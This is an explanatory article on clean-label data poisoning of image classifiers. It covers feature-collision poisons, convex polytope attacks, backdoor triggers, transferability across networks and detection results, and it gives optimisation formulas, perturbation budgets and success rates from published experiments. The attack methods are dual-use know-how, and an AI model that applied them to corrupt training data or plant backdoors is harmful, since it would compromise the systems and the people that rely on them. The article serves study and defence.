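# Poisoned training samples that look natural to people: feature-space overlap, adversarial training and detection

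## What is a poisoned training sample, and what counts as looking natural?

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change what the finished model does. The opportunity arises because modern networks need more samples than most developers can produce and check themselves, so developers collect them from the open web or from their own users. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), an outsider can leave corrupted files online for a collection program to pick up, or send them straight to a system that learns from user submissions, such as a spam filter.

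The crudest poisoned samples have wrong labels, and a person who looks at one will see the mistake. A more careful attacker alters a sample so slightly that it still appears to match its label. Most of the basic research on such poisons uses image classifiers, networks that take a picture's pixel values and output a probability for each class on a fixed list.

### The frog and the aeroplane

CIFAR-10 is a research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs and aeroplanes. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier trained on it to label one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker can't alter that photograph or control any labels, but can contribute pictures of frogs. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) slightly changed the pixels of such pictures, kept the label "frog"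 and added them to the training data. The pictures still look like frogs to people, but a network trained on them can classify the unaltered aeroplane photograph as a frog.

The aeroplane here is the *target instance*, the unaltered test sample that the attacker wants misclassified. The ordinary frog photograph is the *base instance*, and the altered version that goes into the training set is the *poison instance*, or simply the poison. The trained network classifies the poison frog correctly but misclassifies the aeroplane.

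The attack can require more than one poisoned image. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of the network in their frog experiments, a single poison frog failed to make it misclassify the target aeroplane. They then used fifty poisons per attempt, each containing a faint overlay of the target photograph. This succeeded against 70% of the fifty aeroplanes the network was least confident about, and 53% of aeroplanes picked at random. One poison was enough only in an easier setting, where the network had to tell dogs from fish and they retrained only its last layer.

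Poisoning attacks can have goals other than misclassifying one image. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call an attack *indiscriminate* if it lowers accuracy across the board, which the victim is likely to notice in routine testing. A *targeted* attack, like the one with the frogs, changes the outcome for a chosen sample without affecting the rest. A *backdoor* attack makes the network give the attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern, the *trigger*, is present in the input. Gu and colleagues (2017) used a yellow sticker as the trigger to make a traffic-sign classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. A backdoor attacker must later get the trigger into the deployed model's input, whereas a targeted attacker needs no access after training.

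Targeted and backdoor attacks are both usually measured by their *attack success rate*. For a targeted attack, this is the share of attempts in which the network assigns the target to the class the attacker chose. For a backdoor, it is the share of test images from other classes that the network assigns to the chosen class when the trigger is added.

### Feature space, and how much of it the victim retrains

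A deep network processes a picture in layers. The activations in the layer just before the output form a list of numbers (2,048 of them in InceptionV3, the network in the dog and fish experiment), which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the network's *feature space*. Training tends to bring pictures of the same class together in this space, so that the output layer can separate the classes with flat boundaries. Pictures that look alike usually lie close together too, but this is not guaranteed. The method that Shafahi and colleagues call feature collision exploits this by making a poison that looks like a frog but lies next to the aeroplane in feature space.

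Whether the poison stays there depends on how the victim trains the network. Many developers take a public pretrained network, freeze all of it except the last layer, and fit that layer to their own data. This leaves the feature space as the attacker found it. If the developer lets all layers change, the poison can drift back to the other frogs. A developer who trains from scratch, starting from random weights, ends up with a feature space that the attacker has never seen. In the experiments with the fifty frogs, every layer changed and the attack still worked more often than not, although the network had started from pretrained weights. Cinà and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that feature collision works only in fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) and fails once the layers that compute the features change.

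What the attacker knew also matters when assessing a reported attack. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) defines a white-box attacker as having both the training algorithm, including the model parameters, and the labelled samples, a grey-box attacker as having one of the two, and a black-box attacker as having neither. Shafahi and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker by this definition, one who knows the model and its parameters but not the victim's training data. An attacker who lacks the victim's model can train a *surrogate model* on similar data, use it to compute the poisons, and hope that they also work on the victim's model.

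### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an already trained network misclassifies it. The attacker changes the input when the network is in use, while a poisoner changes the training data beforehand and leaves the test image alone. Both face much the same technical problem of finding a small change in the pixels that has a large effect inside the network.

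"Small" needs a definition. Write $\delta$ for the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 255. The *perturbation budget* is the largest $\delta$ that the rules allow, and researchers mostly measure it with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Shafahi and colleagues limited it to 2 out of 255 in a variant of the dog and fish experiment, and the attack still succeeded every time. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it depends on how many values there are. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8, 16 and 32 and $\ell_2$ budgets of 300, 600 and 1,200 on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three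 colours, or 3,072 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 300 spread evenly changes each value by about 5.4 out of 255. Turner and colleagues reported that labels remained plausible at the lowest budgets, images occasionally seemed mislabelled at the middle ones, and distortion was readily visible at the highest.

Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. An $\ell_2$ budget of 300 permits the faint haze just described, but it also permits changing one colour of one pixel from 0 to 255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm to capture perceptual similarity between images, and suggests better notions of that similarity as a direction for future research.

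### Two procedures under the name "adversarial"

The paper by Mądry and colleagues also gives the standard formula for *adversarial training*, a defence in which the developer trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For a training set of $n$ images it comes to

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_j+\delta, y_j)$$

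Here $x_j$ is one of the training images, $y_j$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget in the chosen norm, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change to each image that raises the current network's loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these changed images. In practice the inner search is approximate. *Projected gradient descent* takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it has gone over, and repeats. The developer then updates the network on the altered images and repeats both steps.

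*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used an early version of adversarial training, with a single step instead of a repeated search, and reduced one model's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That model was trained on unpoisoned data and tested on altered inputs, so the result doesn't show that such a network resists poisons. Shafahi and colleagues describe training on their poisons as similar to adversarial training, because a network that already places the altered frog among the aeroplanes learns from a correct label to call it a frog. This makes the network more robust to frogs altered in this way, but it also has the side effect that the attack exploits, which is that the network misclassifies the real aeroplane.

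The same phrase has a second, unrelated use. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real and not the generator's work. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

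The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. If both have unlimited capacity, there is one solution, in which the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half of being real.

The two formulas look alike, but adversarial training maximises over changes to the image, while the contest between networks maximises over the discriminator's parameters (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2020, *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*). Adversarial training produces a classifier that is hard to mislead, whereas the contest between networks produces a generator of realistic images. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) says the two share an adversarial idea but have separate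 objectives. *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the training of generator and discriminator under the heading "Adversarial Training", though *generator-discriminator training* is a less ambiguous name. The difference matters for poisons because attackers have used both procedures to make them.

### Why attackers wanted correct labels

Early backdoor attacks used labels that often didn't match the images. In the attack of Gu and colleagues, the attacker stamps a trigger on randomly chosen training images and gives them all the label that the trigger is meant to produce, whatever they show. The attack is very effective. When Turner and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images among 50,000 training images were enough for it to work.

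Turner and colleagues then tested how hard such poisons are to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images representing carefully inspected or otherwise trusted data. They ran it on a whole training set containing 100 mislabelled poisons and recorded the probability it gave to each image's assigned label. For most poisons, this probability was close to zero. They inspected the 300 images with the lowest probabilities and found over 20 of the 100 poisons.

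The ranking is a weak filter. Nearly 80 poisons ranked below the 300 suspects, and most of the suspects were clean images that the classifier had misclassified because it had so little training. But 300 images drawn at random from 50,000 would contain fewer than one poison on average, so the ranking concentrated the poisons more than thirtyfold. A defender needs to find only a few, because an aeroplane labelled "bird" with a strange mark in one corner is a reason to inspect the rest of the dataset. Researchers are still studying how to clean a dataset using a small verified part of it, for example in *SAGE* (2026).

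In *clean-label poisoning*, every poisoned sample carries the label that a person would give it. An attacker can do this by stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the chosen class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, illustrate the advantage with tweets. Anyone who read a hateful tweet labeled "no hate speech" would notice the wrong label, but they would have no such reason to suspect a harmless tweet that has the same label and contains a trigger.

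Keeping the labels correct weakens the attack. Turner and colleagues tried this on all ten classes, and even with a quarter of a class poisoned (1,250 images, against the 75 that had sufficed with wrong labels), the success rate passed 50% for only one of them. The network can recognise a correctly labelled aeroplane from its ordinary features, so it doesn't learn to rely on the mark in the corner. To strengthen the attack, they first altered the images to make the ordinary features harder to learn from. *HalluProbe* (2026), on backdoors in models that handle both images and text, also describes clean-label backdoors as generally less effective than mislabelled ones, but stealthier and harder to catch by looking for inconsistent labels.

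### Three meanings of "natural"

Authors may mean different things when they call a poison natural, plausible, invisible or stealthy. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean a clean label, others unchanged accuracy on clean data, and others a small share of poisoned samples. Three claims about how an individual sample looks need to be kept separate.

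One sense of looking natural is that **the label is plausible**, meaning a person shown the poisoned sample and its label would agree that they match. The term "clean label" refers only to this sense.

Another meaning of "looking natural" is that **people who examine the sample don't notice the alteration**. The test is whether they can detect tampering, not whether they agree with the label. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, annotators had to pick the one poisoned picture out of five and did no better than chance.

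The last is that **the sample is statistically typical**, meaning that it falls where clean samples of its class commonly fall. Goodfellow and colleagues' generator would produce such samples at its theoretical optimum. A person can't judge typicality from one picture, because it depends on how the sample compares with many others.

Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers routinely use one of these as a proxy for another. Collecting human labels for every poison is laborious, so researchers keep the change too small to see and infer that the label still fits. This inference is reasonable for images but fails easily for text, where a tiny edit such as inserting "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The reverse inference fails too, because a label can fit perfectly even when the tampering is obvious.

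Turner and colleagues print such a case, an aeroplane correctly labelled "airplane" with a plainly visible black-and-white square in the bottom right-hand corner. The simplest targeted attack has the opposite flaw, a natural image with the wrong label. The attacker adds the target photograph itself, unaltered, to the training set under the wrong label, so that a typical photograph of an aeroplane is labelled "frog". Shafahi and colleagues mention in passing that an attacker who controls labels could do this.

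The poison frog is correctly labelled and often looks natural. Shafahi and colleagues judge that an overlay of the aeroplane is often hard to recognise at 30% opacity and noticeable at 50%. But in the feature space of a network trained on clean data, the poison frog lies close to an aeroplane, which is unusual for a frog. A clean label means that a picture matches its class, but an attacker may still have made the sample.

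Typicality also depends on where it is measured. An image can have ordinary pixel values but an unusual position in feature space, which a defender who looks only at the pixels will miss. Researchers use the term *latent separability* for the degree to which poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in feature space. Turner and colleagues did not claim that their poisons were typical. They accepted that a filter might flag them as outliers, but expected that a person who checked a flagged image and found its label plausible would probably let it pass, because standard datasets already contain many poor images.

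## How does overlap in feature space let a correctly labelled image cause a mistake?

A classifier's last layer computes its output from the feature vector alone. If a frog photograph and an aeroplane photograph produce nearly the same features, the last layer produces nearly the same output for both, however different they look to a person. Shafahi and colleagues exploit this by searching for a picture whose pixels are close to those of a frog photograph and whose features are close to those of one particular aeroplane photograph.

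### The feature-collision objective

Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector that the pretrained network computes for a picture $x$, $t$ the target and $b$ the base. The poison $p$ is the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

The feature term, $\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2$, is the squared distance between the candidate picture and the target in feature space. Minimising it alone could return the target photograph itself, which looks like an aeroplane. The pixel term, $\|x-b\|_2^2$, is the squared distance between the candidate and the base in pixel values, and minimising it alone would return the unaltered frog. Increasing $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the original frog but leaves it further from the aeroplane in feature space. The formula contains no label, and the poison ends up labelled "frog" only because the pixel term keeps it looking like one.

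Both terms can be small at once because a network's features depend on thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. For example, a simplified feature might sum the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and given a weight of +1 or −1. Raising every value with weight +1 by 2/255 and lowering every value with weight −1 by the same amount moves each value by less than 0.8% of its range, but shifts the feature by 3,072 × 2/255, or about 24. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.4.

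Real features are nonlinear, and the attacker has to match a whole vector of them, so the example shows only why a collision is possible. Consistent with the example, Shafahi and colleagues observed that the search takes fewer steps when the base picture has a higher resolution and so more values to adjust.

The search starts from the base and alternates between two steps. The forward step moves the pixel values a short way in the direction that most reduces the feature term:

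$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size. The backward step then pulls the result part of the way back to the base:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

Suppose $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25 and the forward step has left a pixel value 10 above its value in the base. The backward step divides that difference by 1.25, which leaves 8. Each round therefore removes a fifth of the accumulated change, and a change lasts only if the forward step keeps renewing it. One that does nothing to bring the features closer shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten rounds. (Taken literally, these two steps minimise the sum with $\beta/2$ in place of $\beta$. This makes no practical difference, because the attacker tunes $\beta$ until the poison looks realistic.)

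In the dog and fish experiment, the search stopped after 1,000 rounds or when the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues chose that threshold because the two most similar training pictures were about 3 units apart.

### Retraining only the last layer rotates the boundary

If the developer freezes every layer but the last, the poison's features stay where the attacker put them, and the last layer has to fit a point labelled "dog" among the fish. This is almost the same as training the last layer on the target photograph itself with the wrong label, but people who check the training data see a correctly labelled dog.

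With two classes, the last layer computes a score $w \cdot f(x) + c$ and classifies the image as "dog" if the score is positive and "fish" if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the weight vector $w$. After training on clean data, both the poison and the target lie on the fish side. The poison is labelled "dog", so once it is added to the training data, classifying it as "fish" increases the training loss. Since its features are fixed, training changes $w$ and $c$ until the boundary rotates past it. The target isn't in the training data, so training does nothing to keep it on the fish side.

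Suppose the poison ends up on the dog side of the boundary, at a distance $m$ from it, and the target lies at a distance $r$ from the poison. If $r$ is smaller than $m$, the target must be on the dog side too. Feature collision works by making $r$ small. It also gives the poison neighbours with different labels, and *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) bases a detection method on this.

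Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack with InceptionV3 as the frozen network. They trained the last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of 1,099 test pictures (698 dogs and 401 fish) was the target once. For each target, they made one poison image, added it to the training set and retrained the last layer from random weights.

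The attack succeeded all 1,099 times. The retrained network gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, so the typical error was not borderline. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst, a drop that a developer would be unlikely to notice. An earlier method by Koh and Liang reportedly succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

They also measured an average angle of 23 degrees between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned networks. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data. In 2,048 dimensions, the boundary can rotate this much without crossing many other points, though it would cross them in a two-dimensional drawing. The 1,800 clean pictures leave at least 248 independent directions in which $w$ can change without altering any of their scores, so the last layer has plenty of freedom to fit one odd point.

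The surplus of weights is also the main reason to be cautious about the 100% success rate, which Shafahi and colleagues warn is not generally possible. Their last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, including the poison. According to them, training will always fit every label in that case, including the poison's, as long as no image occurs twice. Strictly, the feature vectors must also be linearly independent. With much more data, the last layer might be unable to fit the poison's label, and the attack would then probably fail.

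They tried a somewhat harder case by adding 900 cats as a third class, and all 100 attacks succeeded. They argue that the extra class helps the attacker because it raises the number of weights to 6,144, compared with 2,700 clean pictures. But this comparison overstates how easy the pictures are to fit. Each picture now has to score higher for its own class than for both of the others, and there are more pictures than features, so the algebra no longer guarantees a perfect fit. After training, the model still classified every picture correctly.

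A few training points can matter even without a surplus of weights. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to fit the training data and misclassify a chosen test point. Changing two labels among thousands was enough for a classifier to classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. Most points require more changes, since the lowest average they report for a dataset is 3% of the labels. A frozen network with a new last layer is also a linear classifier, applied to features, and feature collision has much the same effect as a changed label.

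In a later benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen network under less favourable conditions. They trained the network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, then froze it and fitted a new last layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 250 from each class. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. With 25 poisons, feature collision succeeded in 22% of attempts. The rate rose to 59% with 100 poisons and 93% with 250, but using 250 means altering every training picture in the base class.

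### Why one poison fails when every layer can change

In their experiments on training all layers, Shafahi and colleagues used a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 data, computed a poison frog image that overlapped with a target aeroplane in feature space, and then continued training every layer with the poison included. After this extra training, the decision boundary had barely moved, but the poison now lay among the other frogs and the target was still among the aeroplanes.

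They attribute the collision to imperfections in the early layers. The attacker's search finds a faint pattern of pixel changes that those layers happen to convert into aeroplane features. When the image is labelled "frog", training can reduce the loss by adjusting the early layers so that the pattern no longer has this effect. The frog and the aeroplane still look very different as pictures, so the network can learn to separate them again in feature space.

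*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes a similar pull in backdoor attacks that use wrong labels. Training moves every picture with a given label towards that label's average feature vector. This helps the backdoor attacker because the mislabelled pictures, which contain the trigger, end up among the class the attacker chose. A single poison frog is labelled "frog", so the same pull moves it away from the aeroplane it was meant to stay next to. Cinà and colleagues are therefore right that, for a single poison, updating the feature extractor removes the collision.

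### Fifty frogs and a faint aeroplane

To keep the poison and the target together during training, Shafahi and colleagues put something of the target into the poison that training can't dismiss as a flaw. They blend the target photograph into the base before the search begins:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

The opacity $\gamma$ is the share of the target in the mixture. At an opacity of 30%, a pixel with a value of 100 in the frog image and 200 in the aeroplane image becomes 130. The poison contains a faint image of the target aeroplane, so a network that learned to ignore it would also ignore some of what identifies the target.

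The attack also uses many poisons, each made from a different frog. To resist them all, the network would have to separate every one from the target while keeping the target among the aeroplanes. The frogs differ in pose, colour and background, but all contain a trace of the same aeroplane, so the network learns to classify pictures with this trace as frogs. When the attack works, full training moves the target's features across the boundary and in among those of the frogs. The final boundary shifts by only a fraction of a degree, compared with 23 degrees in the dog and fish experiment, where the network was frozen and the boundary moved past the target.

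Shafahi and colleagues tested which ingredients the attack needs by leaving out one at a time. For a target aeroplane that the clean network classified correctly with a probability of about 70%, the complete method succeeded with fifty poisons. It failed when they made all the poisons from one frog, when they left out the overlay, and when they used the overlay but skipped the search for a feature collision. The last failure suggests that the attack needs more than a faint aeroplane in the picture. But they illustrate the comparison with a single target, so it is weak evidence of how often each ingredient is necessary. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on the earlier attack, call the overlay "critical" to its success.

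The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons. In attacks that used altered dog images to get a bird image classified as a dog, it reached about 60% with fifty poisons. Each of these rates comes from thirty randomly chosen targets, so the 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A fainter overlay lowered the rate.

The choice of target also seems to matter. The attack's success rate was 70% against low-confidence aeroplanes and 53% against random ones. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that such outliers lie far from the rest of their class, so their predicted class can change without much effect on other pictures. The explanation is sensible, but the difference alone is weak evidence. If the 53% comes from thirty trials like the other rates, a gap of 17 points could easily be chance.

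Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They trained a hundred networks on clean data and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test picture correctly throughout training. They then ran feature collision with a frozen network, using only targets that all the clean networks classified correctly by the end of training. The attack succeeded against 28.4% of the least consistently classified targets but only 1.2% of the most consistent ones. An average over random targets hides this difference and may greatly overstate the danger for a typical well-classified picture.

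Their results also suggest that final confidence is a crude way to pick outliers. In a test with a different attack, they compared two groups of aeroplane images that clean networks classified with near-total confidence at the end of training. The attack succeeded against about 90% of the images that the networks had classified less consistently during training, and 47% of the others.

### The overlay is faint but not small

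The 30% overlay that Shafahi and colleagues used is easier to miss with some pairs of classes than with others. Birds blended into dogs look cleaner than aeroplanes blended into frogs, and some of the frog images are visibly altered. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a person checking labels would be unlikely to object, because they wouldn't know the target or see all the poisons side by side. This is their own judgement of the pictures, which they didn't test on anyone.

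The overlay is a large change by the usual numerical measures. In the example above, it moved one pixel value by 30, almost four times a budget of 8. The pixel term penalises changes but sets no upper limit on them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the method, one of the poisons they made from a photograph of a cat was unrecognisable. In the variant that Shafahi and colleagues tried on dogs and fish, a hard limit replaces the pixel term. After each forward step, the search clips any value that has moved too far from the base.

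The re-test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, also shows how much the attack on a fully trainable network depends on its setting. They started from the original design, with a small AlexNet, fifty poisons and a 30% overlay, but picked the classes and targets at random. The attack succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, a higher rate than any that Shafahi and colleagues report for full training, perhaps because the re-test trained for twice as many passes. They then changed one aspect of the design at a time.

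| Setting in the re-test by Schwarzschild and colleagues | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original design | 92% |
| Pretraining with normalised data, random crops and flips, and a more common optimiser | 51% |
| ResNet-18 in place of the small AlexNet | 4% |
| Change to each pixel value limited to 8 out of 255 | 7% |
| Target photograph mirrored at test time | 7% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute part of the decline in the second row to the optimiser, stochastic gradient descent. Their figures for feature collision don't support this, because the rate was 42% when they applied the same crops, flips and normalisation but kept the original optimiser. Those changes to the data therefore seem to account for the drop.

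In the original paper, Shafahi and colleagues wrote that varied bases prevent a "moderately-sized network" from learning features that distinguish the target from the poisons. A more capable network may learn those features, which would be consistent with the result for ResNet-18, a deeper and much more widely used network. The result with the mirrored target also makes sense if the network has learned traces of one particular photograph. An attacker who wants a physical object misclassified can't count on the camera producing exactly that photograph.

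The explanation so far assumes that the attacker can compute the victim's features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that different networks have different feature extractors, so a collision in one may not exist in another. Feature collision is still a standard test. *SAGE* uses it as one of three representative attacks, along with a successor, bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

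### Is training on these poisons a form of adversarial training?

Shafahi and colleagues compare poisoning with adversarial training, and the comparison is right in one respect, because the victim trains on correctly labelled adversarial examples. In their account, this makes the network more robust, and the misclassified target is a side effect.

The evidence for the gain in robustness is weak. When one poison returned to the other frogs during training, the network had learned to classify that picture, but Shafahi and colleagues report no test on newly altered frogs. Their experiment with a single base is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to adversarial training. The attack fails when all fifty poisons come from one frog, and they explain this by saying that training on many adversarial versions of the same picture *is* adversarial training, which makes the network robust. Their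 supplement therefore contradicts their conclusion, where they treat adversarial training as the cause of the target's misclassification.

Both statements can be true if what the network learns depends on how varied the poisons are. From many altered versions of one frog, the network can learn to recognise that frog whatever the alteration, and the target's position in feature space need not change. If fifty different frogs all carry a trace of the same aeroplane, the network learns to treat that trace as a sign of the class "frog". This explanation is consistent with the feature-space plots, but no experiment in the paper tests it on its own.

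Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, identify a more basic difference between adversarial training and poisoning. Adversarial training recomputes the changes to each picture as the network learns, so the network has to classify correctly everything within a small distance of that picture. Poisons stay the same throughout training, so the network only has to fit those exact pictures, and it can do so by learning something that is wrong for other pictures.

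They replaced every CIFAR-10 training picture with a fixed adversarial version, still correctly labelled, in which each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on these pictures classified only 6.25% of ordinary test pictures correctly, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The same network reached 94.56% when trained on unaltered pictures. It still reached 90.52% when trained on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size, so the damage came from the particular pattern of the adversarial changes.

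Fowl and colleagues had used a network to make the altered pictures, and that network had assigned them the wrong classes. They then relabelled each picture with its wrong class. Networks trained with these labels did almost as well on ordinary pictures as networks trained on clean data. The changes evidently carried information about the other class that a network can learn from but people can't see. Training on the altered pictures with their original labels was therefore much like training on mislabelled data.

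That description also fits the poison frogs. A person looking at a poison frog would say its label is correct, but the label doesn't match the features that the pretrained network extracts from the picture. The comparison has limits, because Fowl and colleagues altered the whole training set to ruin accuracy in general, whereas the targeted attack uses fifty frogs, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, to get one aeroplane misclassified. When they altered only part of the data, the networks did about as well as networks trained on just the unaltered pictures. Their experiments support the mechanism behind the side effect, but they don't show how strong it is in a targeted attack. The targeted attack itself is closer to accidental training on wrong labels than to accidental adversarial training.

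## Does the attack work on a network the attacker has not seen, and does it need the overlap?

In feature collision, the attacker fits the poison to one network. Another network trained on the same pictures may classify almost all of them identically but arrange them differently in its feature space, because training rewards correct outputs and only loosely constrains the features used to produce them. A faint pattern that places a frog image among the aeroplanes in one network's feature space may therefore leave it among the frogs in another's.

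Feature-collision poisons can lose most of their effect even on a second network of the same design. Those that Schwarzschild and colleagues made with a frozen ResNet-18 succeeded in 22% of attempts on that network. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) tried the same poisons on another ResNet-18 with different parameters, and they succeeded in 6% of attempts. On two deeper networks of the same family, the rate was 4%. Even these rates may owe little to the attack, because a last layer trained on 250 pictures per class will sometimes make the mistake the attacker wants without any poisoning. The backdoor poisons of Turner and colleagues, which weren't designed for frozen networks, did about as well, with success rates between 4% and 7% on networks whose parameters the attacker lacked.

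An attacker can train several surrogate models and look for a poison whose features collide with the target's in all of them. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports that this often makes the target visible in the poison, because each poison has to match the target in hundreds or thousands of feature values per network. When the target was a photograph of a fish and the bases were photographs of hooks, one poison showed a fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish.

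### Surrounding the target

The same paper proposes the *convex polytope* attack, which has a looser requirement. The poisons must surround the target but need not lie close to it. Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, so that each picture is a point on a sheet of paper and the boundary between two classes is a straight line. If the target aeroplane is at (0, 0) and two poison frogs are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), the poisons are close to the target, but a vertical line at x = 0.5 still leaves them on the frog side and the target on the aeroplane side. If the poisons are instead at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), they are much farther away, but any straight line that keeps both on the frog side also puts the target there, because it lies between them.

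This works in any number of dimensions. Suppose that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, $f(t)=\sum_j a_j f(p_j)$, where the shares $a_j$ are not negative and add up to 1. The last layer's score is linear, so

$$w\cdot f(t)+c=\sum_j a_j\,\big(w\cdot f(p_j)+c\big)$$

The polytope is the set of all weighted averages of the poisons' feature vectors. If a linear classifier gives every poison a positive score, it also gives a positive score to any target inside the polytope. The paper also proves that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons their assigned label but gives the target a different one.

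To find such poisons, the attacker minimises the distance between the target and the nearest point of the polytope, summed over $m$ surrogate models:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{a_{ij}\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_j a_{ij}f_i(p_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2}$$

Dividing by the length of the target's feature vector stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum. The shares can differ between surrogates, so the target may be in a different part of the polytope in each. The search alternates between finding the best shares for the current poisons and changing the pixels by one small step. It clips any change that exceeds the budget. It also uses dropout, which switches off random units in the surrogates, so that the poisons have to work on many variants of each network.

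In the main test, the attacker had 18 surrogate networks of six designs, trained on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as the eight victim networks. Two of the victim networks had designs that none of the surrogates had. Each victim froze its network and trained a new last layer on 500 other pictures, five of which were poisoned ships. The attacker targeted 50 frog pictures, one at a time. Feature collision with the same surrogates succeeded at most half the time on each victim network, while the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

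The conditions favored the attacker. The paper reports that 1% of the data was poisoned, but each class had only fifty pictures, so the five poisons made up a tenth of all the ships. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 out of 255. The attacker also had the pictures originally used to train the victims' networks. When surrogates and victims had no training pictures in common, Aghakhani and colleagues measured success rates of only 20–25%.

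The two-dimensional drawing also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Five points span at most four dimensions, and the feature space has hundreds, so almost any difference between networks will move the target off the polytope, leaving it nearby at best. The paper acknowledges this and argues that a polytope has a larger neighbourhood than a single poison, so the target has more room to move.

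If the victim trains every layer, surrounding the target with poisons in only the last feature space almost always fails. Surrounding it at several depths of the surrogate networks at once worked much better, with success rates above 60% on victims whose architectures were among the surrogates. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from those of the surrogates.

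### Putting the target in the middle

Once the target is inside the polytope, moving it deeper does not improve the convex polytope objective. Suppose three poisons lie at (−6, −4), (6, −4) and (0, 8) in the two-dimensional space. Targets at (0, 0) and (0, −3.9) are both inside the triangle, so the objective has the same value for both. If another network shifts the target by one unit relative to the poisons, the target at (0, 0) stays inside whatever the direction, but the one at (0, −3.9) may cross the bottom edge.

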